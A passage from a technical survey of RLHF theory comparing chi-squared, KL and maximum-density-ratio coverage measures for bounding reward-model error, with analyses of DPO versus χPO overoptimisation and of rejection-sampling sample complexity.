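Equality holds when all the error falls on responses where w is at its maximum. This bound can be tighter or looser than the chi-squared one. In the flat case, suppose the reward model is off by 1 on one hundredth of the correct responses, by probability, and perfect elsewhere. The mean absolute error is 0.0001, and multiplying it by C_∞ = 100 gives the true value, 0.01. The root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the chi-squared bound is 0.1, ten times too large. But if the error is 0.001 on every response in the rare-set case, the true value is 0.001, while the chi-squared bound is 0.1 and the C_∞ bound is 100.

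Both bounds are cases of Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) defines reward error for any power p as the p-th root of the average of Δ^p, although its main regret bound uses p = 2. Hölder's inequality bounds the comparator's average error by this quantity times e^(D_q/p), where D_q is the Rényi divergence of order q = p/(p − 1). This factor is C_∞ when p = 1 and √C when p = 2. As p grows, q falls towards 1, the order of KL, but the factor also shrinks to 1, and in the limit the inequality only bounds the average error by the largest error. No choice of p therefore gives a bound that depends on KL.

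It pairs with an exponential instead. For any λ > 0, let A(λ) be the average of e^(λΔ(y)) over the base model's responses. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality states that

average error under π* ≤ (KL + log A(λ)) / λ

The proof uses a new distribution, formed by multiplying each base probability by e^(λΔ(y)) and rescaling. The KL divergence of the comparator from this distribution equals KL + log A(λ) − λ × (average error under π*). This divergence cannot be negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. Equality holds when the comparator is the new distribution, that is, when Δ equals (log w)/λ plus a constant, so the KL bound also cannot be improved in general. A small mean squared error does not guarantee a small bound, because A(λ) gives rare, large errors exponentially more weight.

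KL can also appear in a regret proof without controlling the effect of reward-model errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses a KL term to bound how much learned reward a KL-penalised policy loses relative to the comparator, and a separate Cauchy–Schwarz step with C to bound the effect of the reward model's errors. The proof then replaces KL with (C − 1)/2, which is slightly too small. For example, if the comparator is the base model restricted to a set of probability 0.9, KL is 0.105 and (C − 1)/2 is 0.056. The proof sketch by Huang, Zhan and colleagues contains the same mistake. KL never exceeds C − 1, so correcting the mistake changes only a constant.

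### The rare-set case under each bound

In the rare-set case, the comparator gives one time in ten a kind of response that the base model gives one time in a million. Suppose the reward model is off by 1 on this set and perfect elsewhere. The comparator's average error is then 0.1. Each coverage measure gives that figure when it meets the right summary of the error:

| Coverage measure | Error under the base model | Bound on the comparator's average error |
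|---|---|---|
| C_∞ = 100,000 | Mean absolute error, 10^−6 | 0.1 |
| C ≈ 10,001 | Root-mean-square error, 0.001 | 0.1 |
| KL = 1.06 nats | log A(λ) = 0.105 at λ = 11.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing a coverage measure with the wrong error measure gives false bounds. If e^KL replaces C in the chi-squared bound, the result is √2.9 × 0.001, or about 0.0017. The true average error is about 0.1, a hundred times the root-mean-square error under the base model, even though the KL is only about one nat. Multiplying C by the mean absolute error also gives too low a bound, 0.01.

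Huang, Zhan and colleagues write that chi-squared divergence has a "unique property (not shared by KL-divergence)" in that its value expresses how well a reward model's accuracy transfers to another policy. That is right if accuracy means squared error, as it does in most of the theory. Huang, Block and colleagues say their bounds may be conservative because squared error may not be the tightest choice. The case for measuring coverage by chi-squared divergence is therefore as strong as the case for measuring a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error.

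### When light-tailed errors make KL sufficient

Real reward-model errors may be less extreme than the worst case, and KL can then give a useful bound. Suppose the signed error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning its exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best λ in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality then shows that the average signed error changes by at most σ√(2KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound for rewards, with an extra term proportional to KL for somewhat heavier tails. If errors were normal with standard deviation 0.001, their average would change by at most about 0.0015 in the rare-set case, compared with 0.1 under the chi-squared bound.

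KL can give a finite bound even when C is infinite. In the exponential-tail case with t = 1/2, let the error be Δ(u) = u. Its average is 1 under the base model and 2 under the comparator, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with λ = 1/2 bounds the comparator average by exactly 2. The chi-squared bound is infinite because it must also hold for the much worse error in the earlier example, which has the same comparator.

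Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average error, and the change in the average goes to zero as KL does. They also prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily small KL and an arbitrarily large average error. They construct such policies by raising the probability of an error above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average however large t is.

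For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is x^−3 for x of at least 1, so the average error is 1.5 and the root-mean-square error is 1.73. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand has an average error of about 3, a KL of 0.013 and a C of about 1,000. If the policy instead raises the chance of an error above a million to one in a million, the average error is still about 3, but KL falls to 0.00003 and C rises to about a million. The large C is a sign that the average error could be high, even though KL is close to zero. If the errors had no finite mean square, however, the chi-squared bound would not limit the average error either.

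A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so reward-model errors on them are always bounded and never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. But boundedness alone doesn't make the KL bound tight. The rare-set error never exceeds 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.001, yet the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.19. The resulting bound is about 0.28, which is valid but nearly three times the true value and far above what one would expect from ε_RM. The defense of KL needs σ to be close to the root-mean-square error, which is a much stronger condition than a light tail.

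A small average error also doesn't guarantee that optimisation will raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation with a KL penalty will raise it if the true reward is unbounded, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent under the base model. Because of independence, the exponential reweighting acts on the true reward and the error separately, so the true reward rises as it would with a perfect reward model.

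Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error depends on the true reward. The true reward is standard normal. The error has mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost all responses with very high learned reward then have mediocre true reward and a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of responses above a learned-reward threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because responses with true reward near 1 can pass the threshold with a smaller error. Their conclusion still holds, because the true reward stops improving.

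### Measurements of real reward models

Most measurements are of reward scores, since computing errors requires the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if heavy tails in the true reward cancelled them out. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

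A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found that Llama would produce the highest-scoring one with probability of about e^−1340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. By the formula p²/q, its C would be about 10^578. That value is correct for the worst case over all possible errors, but it gives almost no information about this reward model.

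The Llama responses began from random tokens, so the test pooled many contexts, whereas the bounds above concern a single prompt. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also distinguishes pooled from per-prompt tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines individual prompts and reports that the upper tail of the scores closely follows a truncated normal distribution, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Hsu and colleagues also estimate tails prompt by prompt, but they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so their heavy-tailed prompts are not examples of the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

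Reward-model errors are easier to examine on maths problems, because a checker can supply the true reward. For one problem from the school-maths benchmark GSM8K, Huang, Block and colleagues plotted four reward models' scores for correct and incorrect responses from the small model Gemma-2-2B. Under the best reward model, the highest-scoring response was correct, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always choose a correct response. They conclude that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic, though one prompt isn't enough to tell how often.

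*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) provides much broader evidence. Six reward models scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. The spread of the scores therefore depended on whether the response was correct, so a form of the dependence in the counterexample above occurs in real data.

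Light tails don't prevent reward hacking. If both groups' scores are normal, the group with the larger variance supplies the highest score once the number of draws, n, is large enough. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two groups' highest scores are equal at about n = exp(g²/(2h²)), where g is the gap between the means and h is the gap between the standard deviations. With g = 1 and h = 0.3, that is about 260 draws.

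How heavy a tail is also depends on the scale of the scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) creates heavy-tailed rewards with a power transformation that preserves the order of the responses. Best-of-n would therefore make the same choices before and after the transformation, but the condition for KL to control the error could hold before and fail after. Sriraman and Block point out that squared error has a similar weakness, since multiplying r̂ by a positive constant changes the error but not the response that best-of-n returns.

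Sample size is the main limit on all these measurements. When the true tail is exponential, the usual tail-shape estimate from the top 100 of 10,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a bounded or mildly heavy one. A sample of 10,000 responses also has only a 1% chance of including any from a set with probability 10^−6, so estimates of A(λ) and ε_RM from such a sample would almost always miss the rare-set error completely.

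## Training on preferences with a chi-squared or a KL penalty

A developer who trains a language model to maximise a learned reward usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, typically the trained model's KL divergence from it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that KL is too weak to guard against reward-model errors, and add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the coefficient C that governs the effect of those errors. Other researchers have recently defended KL for developers who can collect fresh responses during training or who count the penalty as part of their goal.

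### Direct preference optimization

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r reweights the base model by e^(r(y)/β), as in the exponential-tail case. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log w(y) + a constant for the prompt

where w is now the density ratio of the trained model to the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the constant cancels.

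Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this identity to avoid training a separate reward model. It treats β log w as the reward and adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. In each recorded pair, y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, and DPO maximises the sum over pairs of

log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋))

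Training with DPO resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. But it still amounts to fitting a reward model and then maximising that model's output with a KL penalty, so it has the weaknesses of that penalty.

### The chi-squared penalty and its link function

Huang and colleagues start from a different objective, the expected reward minus βD, where D = (C − 1)/2 for the trained model. Calculus gives the best policy:

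w(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The density ratio now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially.

DPO relies on recovering the reward from the policy, which the cut-off at zero can make impossible. Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often and their rewards are 0 and 1. For any β up to one half, the best policy never gives the worse response. That policy would be the same if the worse response had a reward of −5.

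The remedy is to penalise D and KL together. For each density ratio z, the combined penalty charges (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, averaged over the base model's responses. The derivative of this expression is the link function

φ(z) = z + log z

and the optimal policy satisfies r(y) = βφ(w(y)) plus a constant. Since log z goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, no response with positive base probability gets zero probability, and the policy again determines the reward up to a constant. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, is DPO with φ(w) in place of log w, plus a step that clips the difference within each pair to between −2R_max and 2R_max. The KL part serves only to make this substitution possible. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ above 0 and up to 1.

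The two penalties allow very different maximum density ratios. Since w averages 1 under the base model, some response has w of at most 1, and there φ(w) is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so φ(w) is at most 1 + R_max/β everywhere, and w has the same upper limit. Under KL alone, the limit on w is e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the first limit is 21 and the KL limit is about 485 million.

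Suppose, with the same R_max and β, that the reward model gives a score of 1 to a set of responses with base probability 10^−6 and a score of 0 to everything else. The KL-penalised policy gives responses from this set 99.8% of the time, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives them about 18 times in a million. The KL penalty therefore fails almost completely if the high score is a mistake, and the mixed penalty loses nearly all the available reward if the score is right. This example shows that, at equal β, χPO's bias (the reward it loses even with a correct reward model) can be worse than DPO's. Huang and colleagues describe it as no worse, which holds in the example they study.

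### The guarantee and the choice of β

The main theorem on χPO assumes that the recorded responses are independent draws from the base model and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The class Π of models that training can reach must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. Finally, for every model in the class, the rewards that φ implies for two responses to the same prompt must differ by at most some V_max. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against every comparator is then at most a constant times

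V_max e^(2R_max) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC + V_max² e^(4R_max) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn)

Here C is the comparator's coefficient, so this is a single-policy guarantee. With the best β for a given comparator, the last two terms are no larger than the first.

The proof splits the regret in the same way as for the bandit and applies the chi-squared bound to the comparator and to the trained model, whose coefficient is C_out. Let ε_pair be the root-mean-square error in the implied reward difference between two base-model responses. Huang and colleagues show that the trained model maximises its own implied reward minus βP, where P = D + KL. Therefore

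regret ≤ √C × ε_pair + βP(comparator) + [√C_out × ε_pair − βP(trained model)]

P is at least (C_out − 1)/2 for the trained model, so the bracket is at most a square-root term in C_out minus a linear one, and it can't exceed ε_pair²/(2β) + β/2 however large C_out becomes. Huang and colleagues call βP(comparator) the bias, because it comes from the penalty's pull away from a good comparator, and ε_pair²/β the overoptimization error. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization error.

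A KL penalty can't offset the overestimate in the bracket as the chi-squared penalty does. A trained model that matched the comparator in the rare-set case would have √C_out = 100 and a KL of 1.06. A pure KL penalty would subtract only about β from a possible overestimate of 100ε_pair, while the chi-squared penalty would subtract 5,000β.

One limit on the theorem's practical use is the factor e^(2R_max), which is about 22,000 at R_max = 5. It arises because preferences carry little information about large reward gaps. A judge picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons. Huang and colleagues consider an exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

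The best β is proportional to 1/√C, but the developer doesn't know C. If β is set without accounting for C, the regret bound grows with C instead of √C, and a comparator with C = 100 requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would with the best β. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of bounded reward models, some β achieves the √C rate against all comparators at once, but they do not know how to find it from data.

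They also analyse a version that trains a separate reward model and then maximises its output with a chi-squared penalty. This removes V_max from the bound if the developer smooths the penalty so that a few very large density ratios cannot dominate it.

### An example in which DPO overoptimises

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four responses, where n is again the number of recorded comparisons.

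| Response | Base probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward columns is correct. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in any comparison. Both columns then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It cannot compete with a policy that always gives the good response, for which C = 2n. But the safe response has C = 2 and appears often in the data, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do nearly as well as a policy that always gives the safe response.

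With n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad response 60% of the time, compared with 3% for χPO. Their regrets against the safe response are 0.30 and 0.03, respectively. As n grows, χPO's regret is at most of order 1/√n when β is proportional to 1/√n, while DPO's regret stays above a fixed positive constant for every β up to 1/(2 log n).

A larger β prevents this failure in the one-prompt version. At β = 1/log n, DPO's regret in the same unlucky case is about 0.08 for n = 100 and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. To show that no β is enough in general, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt, on which the safe response has a small reward of log 2/(2 log n) and the others have none. With β above 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the safe response at most two thirds of the time on this prompt, so it loses at least a third of the small reward. DPO's regret is then at least of order 1/log n for every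 β, while χPO still achieves order 1/√n. Halving a regret of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, rather than the fourfold increase needed at order 1/√n.

A popular remedy can fail on the same construction. It adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO that rewards the model for keeping probability on the base model's responses. The remedy derives from a sound pessimistic rule, which is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the data. In the example, this rule selects the safe response, which earns one half under either column. But the practical objective reverses the order, first picking the reward under which the best achievable score is lowest and then training for that reward. The two columns are mirror images, so their best achievable scores are equal, and the method may train for the wrong one. The two orders agree if the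 class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, but classes of neural networks generally aren't convex.

The example also reproduces a puzzling behaviour of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO cuts the safe response from 50% to 40% and the filler from 49% to less than 1%, because it moves probability to a response outside the data. χPO raises the safe response to 93%. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain the same behaviour more favourably in *The Importance of Online Data*. If the data contain only mediocre responses and the model generalises correctly from them, lowering their probability makes room for better ones. A developer therefore can't tell from the falling probabilities alone whether the extrapolation is good or bad.

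### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained Pythia-1b, a small model already fine-tuned on summaries, on about 93,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

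| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The methods perform about equally at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO degrades far less under bad settings, though it too gets worse after four passes at β = 0.05. It also stays closer to the base model in KL at the same β.

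The experiment shows that a penalty somewhat stronger than KL helps, but it provides little evidence about whether chi-squared is the right strength. Huang and colleagues found that large density ratios could destabilise training, so they also tried a gentler link that replaces z with z^(1/4). When the density ratio z is one million, z^(1/4) is only about 32, compared with about 14 for log z. Their listed settings suggest that five of the six χPO results used the gentler link and that only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used the full one. They also chose among four variants of χPO at a given β, a choice that DPO did not have.

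Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested χPO independently in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their own method, PEPO, trains several copies of the model on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all the copies assign high probability. They trained models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, including GPT-4, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting point on AlpacaEval 2. At each method's best epoch, χPO won 70.7% of comparisons when the starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 82.8% when it was Mistral-7B. DPO with supervised fine-tuning won 69.7% and 72.4%, respectively, and PEPO won 76.1% and 87.2%.

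χPO therefore did at least as well as the older remedy but worse than the ensemble. The test does not bear directly on the theorem, which requires the recorded responses to come from the base model. Barla and colleagues isolate this requirement in a problem with three responses, one of which is best and makes up 93% of the data. When the base model has the same distribution as the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the base model gives the best response only 0.025% of the time, χPO fails. The best response has C = 1.08 against the data but C = 4,000 against the base model, so the penalty treats a well-tested response as an almost unknown one.

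PEPO also has a single-policy guarantee in terms of C, and a developer can use PEPO without knowing C. Its exponential factor is much smaller, e^(R_max/2) instead of e^(2R_max). But its bound on the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes the bound too large to be useful for language models. χPO's bound depends instead on the logarithm of the size of the model class. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to private and unreliable preference data.

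### Coverage and fresh data under a KL penalty

Part of DPO's trouble is that it applies the KL penalty only through density ratios on recorded responses. Song and colleagues consider a base model that gives only two of three possible responses. A DPO-trained model can still fit the preferences well if it gives each of those two slightly too little probability and the remainder to the third, but its KL from the base model is then infinite. This does not affect the DPO loss, because the third response is not in the data. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee unless the base model covers every policy.

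Online reinforcement learning avoids this failure. It samples new responses from the model during training, scores them with a reward model and measures KL on them. If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the trained model's KL is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues show that the regret is at most a constant times the product of the root-mean-square reward error and the largest density ratio of any policy within that KL limit.

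This condition is formally weaker than coverage of every policy, but the difference is small for long responses. For outputs of 100 tokens, some response must have a base probability as low as 10^−470. A policy that gives this response one time in a thousand has a density ratio of 10^467 but a KL of only about 1.1 nats, well below the limit of 40 nats when R′ = 1 and β = 0.05. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large. They conjecture that online training with a KL penalty has no meaningful single-policy guarantee, because KL is too weak to produce pessimism. Huang and colleagues agree with them on this point.

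Their evidence for fresh data is more convincing. They propose HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on new responses from the model and needs no new preference labels. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced KL from 69 to 49 nats. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-corrected score of 30.7% after HyPO and 28.4% after DPO. These experiments vary the data on which the penalty is measured but not the form of the penalty, so they do not compare KL with chi-squared.

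### Faster rates when the penalty counts as part of the goal

The strongest theoretical results for KL judge a policy by its expected true reward minus β times its KL from the base model, instead of by reward alone. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave a method that comes within ε of the best value of this objective with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε for small ε. The number for plain reward is usually proportional to 1/ε². The method samples online and relies on good coverage by the base model. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar gain for a learner that explores as it learns. Its total regret after T rounds grows with log T instead of √T.

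*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/ε rate from logged data with single-policy coverage by combining pessimism with the KL penalty. It also proves that penalties with enough curvature, such as the chi-squared penalty, need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition.

A short calculation for the chi-squared penalty shows why. Suppose a developer maximises r̂ minus the penalty βD. Let d be the root-mean-square difference, under the base model, between the density ratios of the resulting policy and the policy that is best for the true reward. Using r̂ in place of r* can cost at most d × ε_RM, but the curvature of the penalty takes back at least βd²/2. The loss on the penalised objective is therefore at most

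d × ε_RM − βd²/2 ≤ ε_RM²/(2β)

Coverage does not appear. Since ε_RM² typically shrinks as 1/n, neither does the usual 1/√n rate.

The KL penalty has less curvature than the chi-squared penalty at large density ratios, where it is nearly straight because the second derivative of z log z is 1/z. The loss then depends on the average squared error under the policies that training produces, and pessimism links those policies to the optimal one. The average of Δ² under a policy can be up to C_∞ times its average under the base model, where C_∞ is that policy's maximum density ratio. This is why the fast rates for KL tend to involve the maximum density ratio, even though Δ² is a squared error. The guarantee of Barla and colleagues has C in its slow rate and C_∞ in its fast rate.

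Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the value of β at which one rate replaces the other. Let K be the number of contexts times the number of arms times C_∞, where C_∞ is measured for the policy that is best for the penalised objective. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss on that objective is K/(βn) when β is above about √(K/n), and √(K/n) when β is below it. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do better in the worst case. For ten equally logged arms and one context, K is at most 100. With K = 100, a million samples and constants ignored, the threshold is β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.001, a tenth of √(K/n). Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, find the same pattern when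 the two distributions in the KL penalty are swapped.

Pessimism matters for these results too. Ji and colleagues cite a greedy method by Wu and colleagues that reaches the 1/n rate without pessimism, but its bound contains a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is again about 485 million, the largest density ratio the KL penalty allows when R_max = 1.

None of this contradicts the case for chi-squared, because regret in true reward can exceed regret on the penalised objective by up to β times the comparator's penalty. For chi-squared, adding that amount to the previous bound gives

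regret in true reward ≤ ε_RM²/(2β) + β(C − 1)/2

With the best β, the right-hand side is √(C − 1) × ε_RM, so the bound again depends on coverage. For KL, a regret of ε in true reward requires β of order ε divided by the comparator's KL. For a fixed comparator, a sample requirement of 1/(βε) then becomes 1/ε², and the fast rate disappears.

The choice of objective depends on why the developer wants the penalty. If staying close to the base model is valuable in itself, perhaps because it preserves abilities that the reward does not measure, the penalised objective is the right one and the fast rates for KL are real gains. If the penalty is only a safeguard against reward errors, the right objective is true reward, and KL needs a separate source of pessimism. Ji and colleagues supply it by counting how often each arm appears in the log. Almost every response in a language-model dataset appears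 once or never, so a developer would have to estimate uncertainty another way. The chi-squared penalty needs only the density ratio, which the developer can compute for any response.

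## How many samples it takes to imitate a better policy

When coverage is poor, choosing among the base model's responses requires many samples, even if the reward model makes no errors. To isolate this effect, suppose the developer knows the density ratio w(y) of every response and wants to return a response with nearly the comparator's distribution, using only draws from the base model.

The usual measure of closeness here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, two distributions at distance ε have expected rewards that differ by at most εR_max. For example, a distance of 0.01 changes expected reward by at most 1% of the reward range.

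### Rejection sampling with a cutoff

The standard method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. Huang, Block and colleagues use a version with a cutoff M:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability w(y)/M, or with certainty if w(y) is above M.
3. Return the first accepted response. After n rejections, return one further draw without testing it.

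When M is at least C_∞, w(y)/M never exceeds 1, so the chance of drawing and accepting y is π_ref(y)w(y)/M = π*(y)/M. Accepted responses therefore have exactly the comparator's distribution. The method accepts each draw with probability 1/M and rejects all n draws with probability at most e^(−n/M). In the flat case with M = 100, it accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one, and the chance that it rejects all of 500 draws is less than 1%.

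With a smaller M, the chance of drawing and accepting y is min(π*(y), Mπ_ref(y))/M. The method caps the comparator's probability at M times the base model's and loses whatever lies above the cap. The lost probability is the excess mass above M:

E_M = Σ max(π*(y) − Mπ_ref(y), 0)

Each draw now passes with probability (1 − E_M)/M, and the total variation distance between the method's output and the comparator is at most

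E_M + e^(−n(1 − E_M)/M)

More draws shrink only the second term. Raising M shrinks the first term but requires more draws. To reach a distance of ε, one can choose M so that E_M is ε/2 and then take slightly more than M log(2/ε) draws. At ε = 0.01, this is about 5.3 times M.

Huang, Block and colleagues mistakenly include a factor of one half on the exponential term when they state this bound. In the flat case with M and n both 100, the true distance is 0.36, but their formula gives 0.18. Correcting the error does not change how the number of draws depends on M.

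### A lower bound for every selection rule

Rejection sampling is close to the best possible method. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, compare it with every selection rule, meaning any way of choosing one of n draws. The rule may be as complicated as one likes and may use full knowledge of both distributions. But, like best-of-n, it returns y with probability at most nπ_ref(y). Wherever the comparator's probability is higher than that, the rule falls short by at least π*(y) − nπ_ref(y). Adding up the shortfalls gives

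total variation distance ≥ E_n

A rule therefore needs at least M draws, where M is the smallest value for which E_M ≤ ε. This holds for every comparator and base model, not only specially constructed hard cases.

In the rare-set case, E_M is 0.1 − M/10^6 for M between 1 and 100,000. It falls to 0.01 at M = 90,000, so no rule can come within 0.01 of the comparator with fewer than 90,000 draws. By the general bound, about 506,000 draws are enough for rejection sampling with M set to 95,000. A rule designed for this case needs only about 94,000. It returns a rare-set response if the draws include one, which happens 9% of the time, and an ordinary response otherwise. The comparator gives rare-set responses 10% of the time, so the distance is 0.01.

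### From coverage measures to cutoffs

The whole curve of E_M is rarely available, so theorists bound it using a single coverage measure. Block and Polyanskiy do this for all f-divergences. An f-divergence D_f is the base model's average of f(w), where f is a convex function that has its minimum, zero, at w = 1. For any such function, f(w)/w never falls as w rises above 1. Wherever w is above M, it follows that w is at most f(w) × M/f(M). Averaging both sides over the base model's responses with w above M gives

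E_M ≤ Pr(w > M) ≤ M × D_f / f(M)

where the probability is under the comparator.

For KL, f(w) is w log w − w + 1, and the right-hand side is at most KL/(log M − 1). Setting this bound equal to ε gives M = exp(1 + KL/ε). For the standard chi-squared divergence, f(w) is (w − 1)², and the right-hand side is close to C/M when C and M are large. Markov's inequality gives the bound C/M directly, because C is the comparator's average of w, so a cutoff of M = C/ε suffices. If C_∞ is finite, M = C_∞ works for every ε, because no ratio exceeds it.

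The chi-squared cutoff can be lowered from C/ε to C/(4ε). The difference w − M is never more than w²/(4M), because (w − 2M)² cannot be negative. Averaging over the base model gives E_M ≤ C/(4M), which equals ε when M = C/(4ε). Huang, Block and colleagues state a cutoff in terms of their general coefficient of order α, but they include a mistaken prefactor of 1/α, which makes the cutoff C/(2ε) at order 2. This cutoff is valid because it is above C/(4ε), but their proof only works without the prefactor and so establishes C/ε.

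Rényi divergences of order α between 1 and ∞ cover the cases between KL and C_∞. Applying Markov's inequality to w^(α−1) gives the cutoff e^(D_α) × ε^(−1/(α−1)), which grows as 1/ε at order 2 and as 1/ε² at order 1.5. The growth becomes steeper as the order approaches 1, and at order 1, which is KL, it is exponential in 1/ε.

The table gives the cutoffs for ε = 0.01 in three of the earlier examples, next to the smallest M that actually works.

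| Example | Smallest M | From C_∞ | From C/ε | From order 1.5 | From KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat case | 99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 3 × 10^200 |
| Rare-set case | 90,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 11 million | 2 × 10^46 |
| Exponential-tail case, t = 1/2 | 25 | none | none | 20,000 | 6 × 10^13 |

C_∞ gives the best cutoff in the first two rows, and KL gives one far larger than necessary in all three. In the third row, C_∞ and C are both infinite, even though a cutoff of M = 25 suffices. The density ratio there is e^(u/2)/2, and integrating its excess over M gives E_M = 1/(4M). C is infinite because it gives heavy weight to enormous ratios, even though the comparator produces responses with such ratios so rarely that a sampler can ignore them. A finite C is therefore sufficient but not necessary for efficient sampling.

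### Why a small KL guarantees so little

Block and Polyanskiy show that an exponential dependence on KL/ε is unavoidable, so the KL cutoffs are not large merely because the proof is crude. Their hard case has two outcomes and resembles the rare-set case. The rare outcome has probability 2ε under the comparator and ε/n under the base model. Then E_n is exactly ε, so any rule with fewer than n draws misses the target.

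For this pair, C is about 1 + 4εn, while KL is about 2ε(log(2n) − 1). C therefore grows linearly with the number of draws required, while KL grows only logarithmically. At ε = 0.01, a pair with C = 10 can require 226 draws, close to the cutoff of C/(4ε) = 250 for every pair with that C. At the same ε, a pair with a KL of one nat can require 7 × 10^21 draws.

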